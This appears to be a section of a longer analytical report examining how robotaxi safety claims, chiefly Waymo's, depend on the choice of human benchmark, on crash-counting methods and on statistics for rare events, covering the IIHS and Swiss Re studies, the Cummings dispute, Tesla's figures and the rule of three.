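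Ridership also depends on where the cars operate. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* attributes part of the growth to new cities. According to FutureSearch, Waymo was still describing its total as "over half a million trips each week" in November 2026. Demand may have levelled off, the company may have been short of cars, or it may have stopped publishing exact numbers. These figures don't measure what passengers think of the risk. Passengers may ride because the car is clean or cheap, or because it came first.

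People who live near robotaxis seem to like them more. Briefly's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports a survey of more than 3,000 US consumers in which support for legal robotaxis was higher in Waymo's service areas, at 52%. Familiarity may have increased support, or Waymo may have started in cities where people already liked new technology. Intertraffic's *Over half in UK not ready for autonomous vehicles* describes a London trial with 70 members of the public. The share who agreed that automated vehicles would be safer than human-driven ones rose from 68.3% to 83.6% after the demonstrations. These participants started out far more favourable than YouGov's respondents. The demonstrations changed their opinion even though a few uneventful minutes in a car provide almost no evidence about its crash rate.

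Some objections to driverless cars have nothing to do with crashes. UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* reports a national survey in which over six in ten respondents thought it likely or certain that they would stay out of driverless cars, and about 85% expected drivers to lose their jobs because of the technology. Someone who avoids the cars because of job losses could still accept all of Waymo's published safety figures.

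Ridership also doesn't measure acceptance among people outside the car. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than drivers did. It also notes that researchers mostly ask people how risky they find automated vehicles, and seldom ask how risky they find the human drivers around them.

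### Acceptance and good decisions

Persuading more people to use an AI system improves their decisions only if the system is better for them than the alternative. A campaign could persuade people to take robotaxis instead of a safer train, and it would look like a success in a survey of acceptance. A well-informed person might also turn down a safe self-driving car because they enjoy driving.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes experiments in which people classified samples with help from an AI that gave biased advice. Of the participants warned that the AI could make errors, 93% later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who were not warned. The participants who most readily followed the biased advice made more classification mistakes, found the AI more helpful, and were more willing to trust AI in healthcare.

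## How much does the choice of human benchmark change the result?

According to Waymo, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) puts the reduction in police-reportable crashes at 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco. An engineering professor has argued that Waymo's cars are, at best, four to six times as dangerous as the average driver. All of these figures rely heavily on the crash reports that US law requires from robotaxi companies. No equally complete record exists for human drivers, so each analyst has to construct a human benchmark.

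Waymo employees produce the company's own figure. IIHS, a research body funded by car insurers, paid for the main outside check, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* calls the study independent. That is fair for the funding and the judgements about crashes, but Waymo supplied the mileage.

| | Waymo | IIHS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
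| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 50 million |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.51 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

The two studies' percentages almost match, but the underlying rates differ by a factor of about two and a half. Waymo counts every alleged injury in its own crashes, then raises the human figure to allow for unreported injuries. Teoh and colleagues dropped Waymo's most trivial crashes and did not adjust the police figures for humans. Each method treats Waymo and human crashes roughly alike, so the differences in counting largely cancel out in the percentages. This agreement makes the injury result more convincing than either study would on its own.

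The choice of outcome also matters. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim to be "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". Waymo's figures for serious injuries support that multiple, but an 82% reduction in injury crashes is a factor of 5.6, and a 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes is a factor of about 3.

### Which robotaxi crashes count?

Until June 2025, robotaxi companies had to report almost any physical contact. In one reported incident, a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot, which few human drivers would mention to the police. Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates and incidents that happened off public roads, were not crashes, or occurred while a person was driving. That left 736 crashes involving several companies.

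The researchers then read the companies' descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company name on it. They treated any crash in which an airbag went off as reportable. They judged a police report unlikely if somebody complained of pain but then left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases.

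Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 372 of the 736 crashes. The researchers answered "yes" for 25 of those 372, "maybe" for 39 and "no" for 308. The human rate was 4.06 per million miles.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% fewer |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| All | 372 | 7.45 | 83% more |

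The choice of which crashes to count can therefore turn a large advantage into a large disadvantage. Counting all 372 would be unfair, because the human figure includes only crashes that police recorded. Teoh and colleagues included the "maybe" cases to avoid favouring Waymo.

They also checked their answers against signs of police involvement in the federal data. Police were involved in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes. The researchers took this as evidence that they had overestimated how many crashes people would report. But the "no" group is so large that 16% of it is about 92 crashes. Across all three groups, police were involved in roughly 180 crashes, more than the 159 that the researchers counted as reportable. If the same shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 of their crashes, and the reduction would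 be 59% instead of 68%. However, police may be more likely to respond to a crash involving a robotaxi, so 59% probably understates the reduction.

Reading descriptions by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used an AI model to classify the reports and judged 26.8% of crashes possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. But the companies write these descriptions, and they often leave out facts that they enter elsewhere on the form. Among crashes where the form named a police agency, the model classified almost half as unreportable because the description never mentioned the police. The model's output also tended to follow the company's account. Point-of-contact data showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them.

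### Why San Francisco gives both 35% and 90%

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, a category that includes crashes that damaged only the cars. For injury crashes alone, the rates in the study were 0.31 per million miles for Waymo and 1.28 for human drivers, a reduction of 76%.

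The remaining gap, between 76% and 90%, reflects differences in period and method. The IIHS figure is based on 5 injury crashes in 16 million miles up to the end of 2024. Waymo's figure covers 82 million miles in the Bay Area up to June 2026 and uses a much higher human benchmark.

Police records may help explain why the 35% is so low. Injury crashes make up 53% of the crashes involving human drivers in the San Francisco data, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Police around San Francisco may therefore record fewer minor collisions, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. Arizona also requires people to report damage above $300, whereas California's threshold is $1,000. Streetsblog USA (2026) likewise suspected that inconsistent reporting explained the San Francisco result.

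The boundary of the area probably matters even more. Waymo's driverless service in those years covered roughly the city of San Francisco, but the IIHS benchmark also includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Teoh and colleagues defend the larger area as easy to define and reasonable, since people drive throughout the region. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), a study by Waymo employees, used San Francisco County alone. Its human rate for 2022 was 5.86 police-reported crashes per million miles, compared with 2.40 in the IIHS study. Against the higher benchmark, the same Waymo crash rate would be 73% lower than the human rate instead of 35% lower.

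For injury crashes, the available human benchmarks for San Francisco differ by a factor of five:

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's current rate of 0.67 would be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wider urban area, police reports, 2022 to 2024 | 1.28 | 48% lower |
| County, police reports, 2022 | 3.98 | 83% lower |
| County, corrected for unreported crashes, 2022 | 5.82 | 88% lower |
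| Waymo's current benchmark, also adjusted for location | 6.71 | 90% lower |

The 48% figure is too pessimistic because it compares every injury alleged in Waymo's crashes with only the injuries police recorded across a wider area. Of the steps in the table, moving from the urban area to the county changes the result by far the most. The county seems the better match for a service that ran on dense city streets, although Waymo's own staff chose it.

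In the other cities in the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers would have had in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 4% more in Austin. The Austin figure means very little because it compares just 2 Waymo crashes in 555,000 miles with about 1.9 expected for human drivers.

### Crashes that people never report

A US government study estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page corrects for this by raising the number of human injury crashes in police data. If only 68% of injury crashes are reported, the true number is the reported number divided by 0.68, or 47% higher.

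Removing the correction lowers Waymo's human benchmark from 3.77 to 2.56 injury crashes per million miles (3.77 × 0.68). Waymo's rate of 0.67 is then 74% below the benchmark, rather than 82%. The correction matters most where Waymo's advantage is smallest. Without it, the reduction falls from 65% to 49% in Los Angeles, but only from 90% to 85% in San Francisco.

The human benchmark needs some correction for unreported crashes when the robotaxi data include every alleged injury, but it is hard to choose the size of that correction. The 32% is a national estimate based on police records, insurance claims and a telephone survey, and Waymo acknowledges that it may not fit the cities where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues point out that such corrections also assume that the crashes people don't report resemble the minor crashes that robotaxi companies have to report.

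Counting only crashes in which an airbag deployed avoids the problem, because an airbag either deploys or doesn't. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle, without correcting the human figure. People probably fail to report some of these crashes too, in which case the true reduction is larger. This is good evidence that Waymo's advantage doesn't come from the correction.

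For crashes that damage only property, the correction is much larger and less certain. Waymo's page gives the unreported share as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. The first multiplies the police figure by 2.5 and the second by 3.3, so the choice between them changes the human benchmark by about a third.

### Crashes, vehicles and people

Mixing up crashes and crashed vehicles can bias a comparison as much as any of these choices. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023), also by Waymo employees, counted about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the US in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles that year, which gives 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

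Waymo's rate in the IIHS study, 1.28 per million miles, is 33% lower than the human rate of 1.9, which counts crashes, and 61% lower than the human rate of 3.3, which counts vehicles involved in crashes. The 61% figure is the fair one because it compares vehicles with vehicles. An analyst can easily use the 1.9 rate by mistake, because official summaries often list only the number of crashes.

Counting injured people, which seems more natural still, would create a different problem as robotaxis became common. If two Waymo cars hit each other and hurt one person, that one injury is divided by the miles both cars drove. The injury rate could therefore fall as the fleet grew, even if each car crashed as often as before. The federal reports also give only the worst injury in each crash, so nobody can calculate this rate from them.

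Miles per crash distorts averages as well as differences between fleets. For example, a fleet might drive 1 million miles downtown, at 100,000 miles per crash, and 1 million miles in the suburbs, at 900,000 miles per crash. The average of the two figures is 500,000, but the fleet has had about 11 crashes in 2 million miles, or one every 180,000 miles. If the suburban figure then rose to 1.9 million, the average would double to 1 million, but the fleet would have only about 0.6 fewer crashes over the same mileage.

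### Where the cars drive

Robotaxis spend much of their time in busy districts, where people also crash more often. Waymo therefore divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by the share of its own miles driven there:

benchmark = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

Here *w* is the share of the robotaxis' miles in an area and *h* is the human crash rate in the same area. Suppose people crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles downtown. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that drives 70% of its miles downtown should be compared with a human benchmark of 4.8. If the fleet crashes 2.4 times per million miles, its rate is 14% below the city average but 50% below the rate for people driving the same mix of areas.

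The adjustment seems to matter less than this. Waymo's current injury benchmarks for Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco are 8% to 15% higher than the corrected county figures for 2022, and some of the difference may come from newer data and larger service areas. The choice of city matters far more. Waymo's human benchmark is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.44 in Atlanta. Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be 62% against a corrected national average of 1.76 for 2022.

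The adjustment can't account for the time of day, because the data on human mileage in each area are yearly averages. People crash more often per mile late at night. Of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. If robotaxis do an unusually large share of their driving at night, the benchmark is too low and the comparison understates how safe Waymo's cars are.

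The types of road also differ. Almost half of those Waymo crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, although the police data often lack a speed limit. These shares can't show who drives more safely on a given road, because nobody has published how many miles Waymo and human drivers cover at each speed limit. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that dividing crashes by miles doesn't make a comparison valid if the driving conditions differ.

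### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars had nobody on board when they crashed. Of these empty cars, 81% were in crashes that injured nobody and damaged only property, compared with 55% of the occupied ones.

Jang estimated how much empty vehicles affect injury comparisons with human drivers, across all the companies that report driverless crashes. Among crashes above a set severity, 28% of those involving driverless vehicles injured somebody, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless vehicle had passengers, the share was 44%. Empty vehicles therefore explain about 42% of the apparent difference in harm.

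The effect on the injury rate is smaller. Teoh and colleagues recorded 14 Waymo injury crashes and 7 more of unknown severity. Counting the unknown cases as injuries for both Waymo and humans gives a reduction of 75%. If crashes of empty Waymos had hurt people as often as crashes of occupied ones, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21, and the reduction would have been about 66%. This is only a rough test, because cars carrying passengers may use different routes from cars driving to their next pickup or a charging depot.

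Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployment have fallen by about as much as crashes with injuries. This is a strong argument that its cars avoid collisions. Someone assessing how well the software drives should remove the benefit of empty seats, but a city counting injured residents should not.

### What insurers see

Using insurance claims avoids the problem of deciding what the police would have recorded. Swiss Re's comparison over 25 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. A smaller Swiss Re study, covering 3.8 million driverless miles, found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. Waymo employees co-wrote both studies. Both counted third-party liability claims, in which somebody seeks compensation from the driver or company they hold responsible.

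The reduction in injury claims is larger than Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes, probably partly because other people caused many of Waymo's crashes. A driver who runs into the back of a stopped robotaxi is unlikely to win compensation from Waymo. Claims therefore measure the software's own mistakes better than crash counts do, although they also depend on who decides to claim.

The larger study's separate comparison with recent models also shows how much difference a newer car makes for human drivers. Its percentages imply that people in the newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Both estimates are calculated from rounded percentages, so they could be several points out.

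### The dispute over Cummings's figures

Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser at NHTSA, reached a far less favourable conclusion from a study of crashes in California between December 2021 and November 2023. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) gives rates that work out at about 2.2 non-fatal crashes per million miles for the average human driver, nearly 14 for Uber and Lyft drivers, and about 10 for Waymo. Cruise and Zoox, another robotaxi company, had rates as high as 30 and 40. Cummings told Land Line that Waymo was at best on a par with rideshare drivers.

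Kusano and colleagues at Waymo had already objected to this kind of comparison, arguing that crash reports covering any property damage should not be compared with databases of police-recorded crashes. The IIHS study supports their argument. Waymo's driverless cars had 7.45 crashes per million miles before its researchers removed minor incidents, not far from Cummings's 10, and 1.28 afterwards. If Cummings's figure for average drivers counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles, it is also too low by a factor of about 1.8.

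Rideshare drivers are in principle a fairer benchmark, since they do the same job as Waymo's cars on similar streets. But estimates of their crash rate vary widely. Kusano and colleagues cite a University of Michigan study that fitted sensors to a San Francisco fleet used mostly for ride-hailing and found 64.9 crashes per million miles, including very minor ones. Waymo's rate of about 10 is 29% below Cummings's figure for rideshare drivers and 85% below the Michigan figure.

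Waymo's researchers also called their overall result for crashes with any damage or injury inconclusive. Across all locations, three of their comparisons showed a clear reduction and three did not. Their other benchmark for San Francisco, from corrected police data, was 10.49 instead of 64.9. Many of these crashes are very minor. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both parties' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

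Cummings considered crash rates scientifically invalid and was more interested in what caused the crashes. In nearly half of them, another vehicle hit the robotaxi from behind, about twice the share for human drivers. Cummings blamed many of these on "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for something that isn't there.

Waymo's later figures show a similar pattern. Rear-end collisions make up 48% of its injury crashes, but only about 17% of those expected from human drivers. Waymo had fewer of these collisions than the benchmark predicted, 88 rather than 169, but they form a large share of its total because other types of crash are much further below the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven ones, although the confidence interval ran from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase.

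Jang compared how often vehicles strike others with how often they are struck, which requires no mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Phantom braking could exaggerate this contrast by causing more people to run into robotaxis, so the figures don't refute Cummings's explanation. They do count against the idea that Waymo's cars have more rear-end crashes per mile than human drivers.

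### A checklist for fair comparisons

In January 2024, researchers from companies, insurers and universities met in Washington to discuss how to make such comparisons. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) presents the fifteen recommendations that resulted. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, and the studies are "retrospective" because they look back at real crashes instead of predicting them from simulations.

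The central recommendation is to make crash and mileage data comparable between automated vehicles and human drivers. Where doubt remains, researchers should test other assumptions or choose the one that makes the automated vehicles look less safe. They should also describe the vehicles and places they studied, state the uncertainty, and report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. They should be careful when drawing conclusions about severe crashes from minor ones, because their causes often differ.

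Cummings's comparison with average drivers doesn't meet the checklist's central recommendation, because it defines a crash differently for each side. But the checklist leaves many decisions open. It doesn't specify whether San Francisco's benchmark should include Oakland, so two studies could both follow it and report reductions of 35% and 73%. The checklist is most useful for making researchers disclose such choices, so that others can change them and see how the result changes.

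The people who wrote the checklist also had interests in the results. The lead author and three others worked for Waymo, two worked for Cruise, and the second author, Teoh, later led the IIHS study. Waymo has assessed its own research against the checklist. An interviewee told The Argument that the analysis would be "more credible if it didn't come from Waymo", but that nobody else had taken it on. The IIHS study has since filled part of that gap.

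### Tesla and supervised driving

Tesla publishes miles per crash for cars using its driver assistance, alongside an average for US driving. The driver of a car using this system is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. The RAVE checklist excludes such supervised systems because drivers switch between manual and automated driving and companies may depend on customers to report crashes.

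The mix of roads alone can make a driver-assistance system look much safer than it is. Suppose people crash once per million miles on freeways and four times per million miles on other roads, and drive a third of their miles on freeways. Their average is 3 crashes per million miles. Now suppose they use the system mainly on freeways, which account for 90% of its miles, and it has no effect on safety. Cars using it will crash only 1.3 times per million miles. Expressed as miles per crash, the form Tesla prefers, that is 770,000 compared with 330,000, so a system with no effect on safety would appear more than twice as safe as ordinary driving.

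Both Waymo and IIHS avoid this problem by removing freeways from the human data they compare against. Waymo has since calculated separate freeway benchmarks to prepare for driving on freeways (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025).

Teslas are also newer than the average American car. The Swiss Re results suggest that this could reduce insurance claims by very roughly 15% to 20%. That would not explain a several-fold difference in crash rates, but it adds to the effect of the roads. Tesla's customers may also differ from other drivers in age, income and where they live.

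The human supervisor's effect is harder to separate out. When the driver corrects the software's mistakes, as safety drivers did in California's tests, those mistakes don't show up in the crash rate. The driver may also turn the system off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, leaving the most dangerous miles to manual driving. But IIHS warns that supervising is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much, so using it could make people worse at responding when they are needed.

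Federal crash reports don't resolve this. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla accounts for nearly 4,000 of the reports on driver-assistance crashes, or about 85%. Lambert points out that Tesla's systems have probably driven more miles than any other carmaker's, so the total doesn't necessarily mean they are more dangerous. Because Tesla withholds almost all of its crash descriptions, outsiders can't sort the crashes as Teoh and colleagues did for robotaxis.

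A fairer test would compare the same drivers in the same cars on the same roads, with the system available on some randomly chosen days and not on others. Researchers would count every crash on both kinds of day, including those after the driver took over or switched the system off. The result would show whether giving people the system makes them safer, but not how safely the car could drive alone.

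## What can be concluded from few failures or none?

In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI said that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even a dangerous fleet can have a record without failures if the distance is short enough.

### The rule of three

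Statisticians usually model rare failures with the Poisson distribution, which assumes that failures happen independently and at a constant average rate. A fleet with *r* failures per mile that drives *n* miles should expect *rn* failures, and its chance of having exactly *k* is

e^(−*rn*) × (*rn*)^*k* ÷ *k*!

The probability of no failures is e^(−*rn*). A fleet with one expected failure therefore has a 37% chance of having none, and a fleet with three expected failures has a 5% chance.

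To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set the chance of no failures to 5% and solve for *r*:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, if a system has driven *n* miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n* per mile. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. The bound is not an estimate of the rate, which may be far lower. By the same rule, showing with 95% confidence, through testing alone, that a system meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours without a failure.

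For Tesla, the bound is 3 ÷ 0.38, or about 7.9 failures per million miles. Human drivers in the IIHS study had 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, so Tesla's record is compatible with cars that crash almost twice as often as people. At the human rate, drivers would average about 1.5 such crashes over 380,000 miles and have a 21% chance of none. Tesla would need a total of about 740,000 miles without a failure to bring the bound below the human rate.

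This calculation assumes, in Tesla's favor, that "notable" covers every police-reportable crash. The word has no standard meaning in crash statistics. If it meant only crashes with a serious injury, human drivers would have had about a 92% chance of matching Tesla's record, going by Waymo's human benchmark. Tesla's heavily redacted crash reports don't settle the question. Understanding AI found two injury crashes in Tesla's robotaxi reports for July 2025 and none from August to mid-March. Tesla's cars hadn't driven far enough for anyone to tell whether they were dangerous, and none of this suggests that they are.

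The same caution applies to some of Waymo's results. Its page shows 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, because Waymo counted none in those cities.

| | Los Angeles | Austin | Atlanta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miles driven | 67.1 million | 21.1 million | 8.6 million |
| Serious crashes expected of human drivers | 10.1 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Chance that human drivers would have had none | about 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 7 |
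| Upper bound for Waymo, per million miles | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Human rate, per million miles | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Waymo's cars have a record of no serious crashes, or "100% fewer" than people, in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that the cars have fewer serious crashes than people there, but the Atlanta record is also compatible with their having more.

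### Three crashes in 271 million miles

Waymo's overall record contains about 3 serious crashes, so the rule of three doesn't apply, but the same reasoning gives an interval for the average number of crashes. The lower end is 0.6, the average at which 3 or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is 8.8, the average at which 3 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Waymo uses this method for the error bars on its crash rates.

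Human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over the same 271.3 million miles, so the interval corresponds to a reduction of roughly 85% to 99%, or about 7 to 94 times fewer crashes. Given that range, Waymo's "20x fewer" looks much less exact.

This interval splits the 5% between its two ends, whereas the rule of three puts all of it at the upper end. When there are no failures, splitting it raises the upper bound from 3 failures to 3.7. This puts Austin's bound slightly above the human rate, so whether Austin's result counts as statistically significant depends on which convention is used.

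When a small sample is compared with a much larger one, almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller one. Waymo makes this point in response to the objection that 271 million miles is tiny next to the trillions that Americans drive each year. In its example, 30% of the students in a district fail a test and 10 out of 20 fail in one class. The class might just have been unlucky, and comparing it with a whole state instead of the district barely changes how likely that is. Waymo also recalculated an earlier comparison, based on 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, with human samples of different sizes. Once the human sample passed 100 million miles, making it larger hardly changed the uncertainty interval.

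Drivers expected to have 58 serious crashes would almost never have only 3 by chance. The data are therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark, but they don't show precisely how many fewer.

One more crash shows how unstable the multiple is:

| Serious Waymo crashes | Reduction | Times fewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 96.5% | 29 |
| 3 | 94.8% | 19 |
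| 4 | 93.1% | 14.5 |
| 5 | 91.4% | 12 |

A fourth crash would lower the percentage by less than two points but cut the multiple by a quarter, because the multiple's denominator is the small number of crashes.

That fourth crash may already have happened. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report of a collision in June 2026 in Scottsdale, near Phoenix. An SUV travelling at high speed hit a Waymo that had stopped at a red light, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo's figures imply only one serious crash in the Phoenix area, probably the one that killed a motorcyclist in Tempe in September 2025, so they don't seem to include the Scottsdale crash.

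Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report records an incapacitating or fatal injury. If it can't get the report before publishing, it marks the crash as "unknown". The police may have judged the Scottsdale driver's injuries to be less than incapacitating, or their report may not have arrived in time.

### Why 275 million miles is not enough

Deaths are rarer than serious injuries, so they take even longer to measure. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. They treated each mile as a trial with a probability *R* of no death. To reach confidence *C*, the cars need

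*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*)

miles without a death. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so at 95% confidence *n* is 275 million. The rule of three gives the same answer (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million). A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test driving before it launched them.

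Waymo has now driven 271.3 million miles, but it says that it still doesn't have enough miles to test deaths separately. Even 275 million miles would be enough only for a fleet without any deaths, and Waymo's cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by June 2026.

The first was the San Francisco crash of January 2025, when a speeding SUV pushed another car into an empty Waymo. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes it as the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle. The second was in Tempe, where a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian. Another car then hit the motorcyclist and drove off, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025).

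A third death followed in Dallas in August 2026. The June figures don't include it because it happened later and outside the five areas they cover. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that an SUV going about 35 mph struck a man who had stepped into the road and threw him about 30 feet into the Waymo's lane. The Waymo had already slowed from 24 mph to about 5 mph, and he hit its left rear side. Police said nobody was at fault.

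Waymo's cars don't seem to have caused any of these deaths, but they are included because the human rate also covers deaths regardless of fault. Comparing fault fairly would require the rate at which human drivers cause fatal crashes.

Each death raises the distance that Waymo needs to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles:

| Deaths | Miles needed at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 275 million |
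| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would be expected to have about 3 deaths over Waymo's mileage, with a 43% chance of 2 or fewer. So we can conclude almost nothing from Waymo's 2 fatal crashes about whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes, and includes freeways, trucks and motorcycles.

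Kalra and Paddock also give much larger figures for cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers. A fleet would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% below the human one, and 215 billion miles if the rate were 5% below. Large improvements take far fewer miles to detect. A fleet with an 80% lower death rate would have about an 87% chance of passing the test at 578 million miles, because it would probably have had no more than two deaths by then.

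A company that checks its record every quarter and announces the first favourable result has more than a 5% chance of passing by luck. Waymo says it guards against this by publishing its benchmarks in advance and by waiting to run each test until it calculates that it has enough miles to detect a difference.

In the meantime, Waymo cites a simulation in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers now cause. But the simulation can't show what new kinds of fatal crash the software might cause, because it included only crashes between human drivers.

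### New software, new cities, new roads

Waymo's record combines the miles driven by every version of its driving software. One of its crash reports on Platform Aeronaut lists "Version 10" in January 2026, and another lists "Version 11" in June. A rider today wants to know about the current version, which has driven only some of those miles.

Suppose a new version were ten times as likely as the average so far to be in a serious crash. It would have about two such crashes on average in its first 20 million miles, with an 11% chance of none. If it had two, the overall reduction shown on the page would fall only from 95% to 92%.

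Waymo replies that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse, and notes that studies of automatic emergency braking often combine systems from several manufacturers. Recent miles also make up more of the data because the fleet has grown. About a third of Waymo's miles were driven in the first half of 2026.

Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many injuries the fleet has prevented so far, but it is a weak check on a new release. Counting more common types of failure gives a better early warning. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so a version that doubled the rate would have about 27 in 20 million miles instead of 13. That count would miss a defect that caused only rare, severe crashes.

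A new city raises similar doubts. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that the company opened its Dallas service to everyone on 4 August 2026, after carrying nearly 150,000 riders there since February. The safety data covers neither Dallas nor Las Vegas, where an SUV driver was seriously hurt in July after hitting a Waymo from behind. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* notes that this Waymo was a Zeekr, not one of the company's usual Jaguars. The Zeekr's passengers were therefore relying on results from other places and perhaps mostly from another model of car.

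There is some reason to expect those results to carry over, because Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies much less from city to city than the human rate does. Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. If this pattern holds, Waymo's crash rate in a new city should be easier to predict than the percentage by which it will fall below the human rate there. But Waymo acknowledges that none of its current cities gets much snow, so the pattern is weak evidence of how its cars would do in a Boston winter.

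Freeways are a bigger change. The published comparison leaves them out, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Waymo was about to start driverless freeway testing in Dallas, the last step before offering freeway routes to the public. A low crash rate on city streets can't show how the cars will behave at 65 mph, where stopping in a lane is much more dangerous.

### When a whole fleet fails at once

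The Poisson model assumes that failures are independent, but robotaxis share software, maps and phone networks, so a single fault can affect all of them at once. Apollo Go announced more than 118 million driverless miles two months before its cars stopped all over Wuhan, according to Understanding AI.

For fleet-wide failures, it makes more sense to count days of operation or software updates than miles, because a thousand cars running the same faulty update do not provide a thousand independent tests of it. After 1,000 days without a fleet-wide failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 per day, or about one a year. After 50 updates without one, the bound is about 6% per update.

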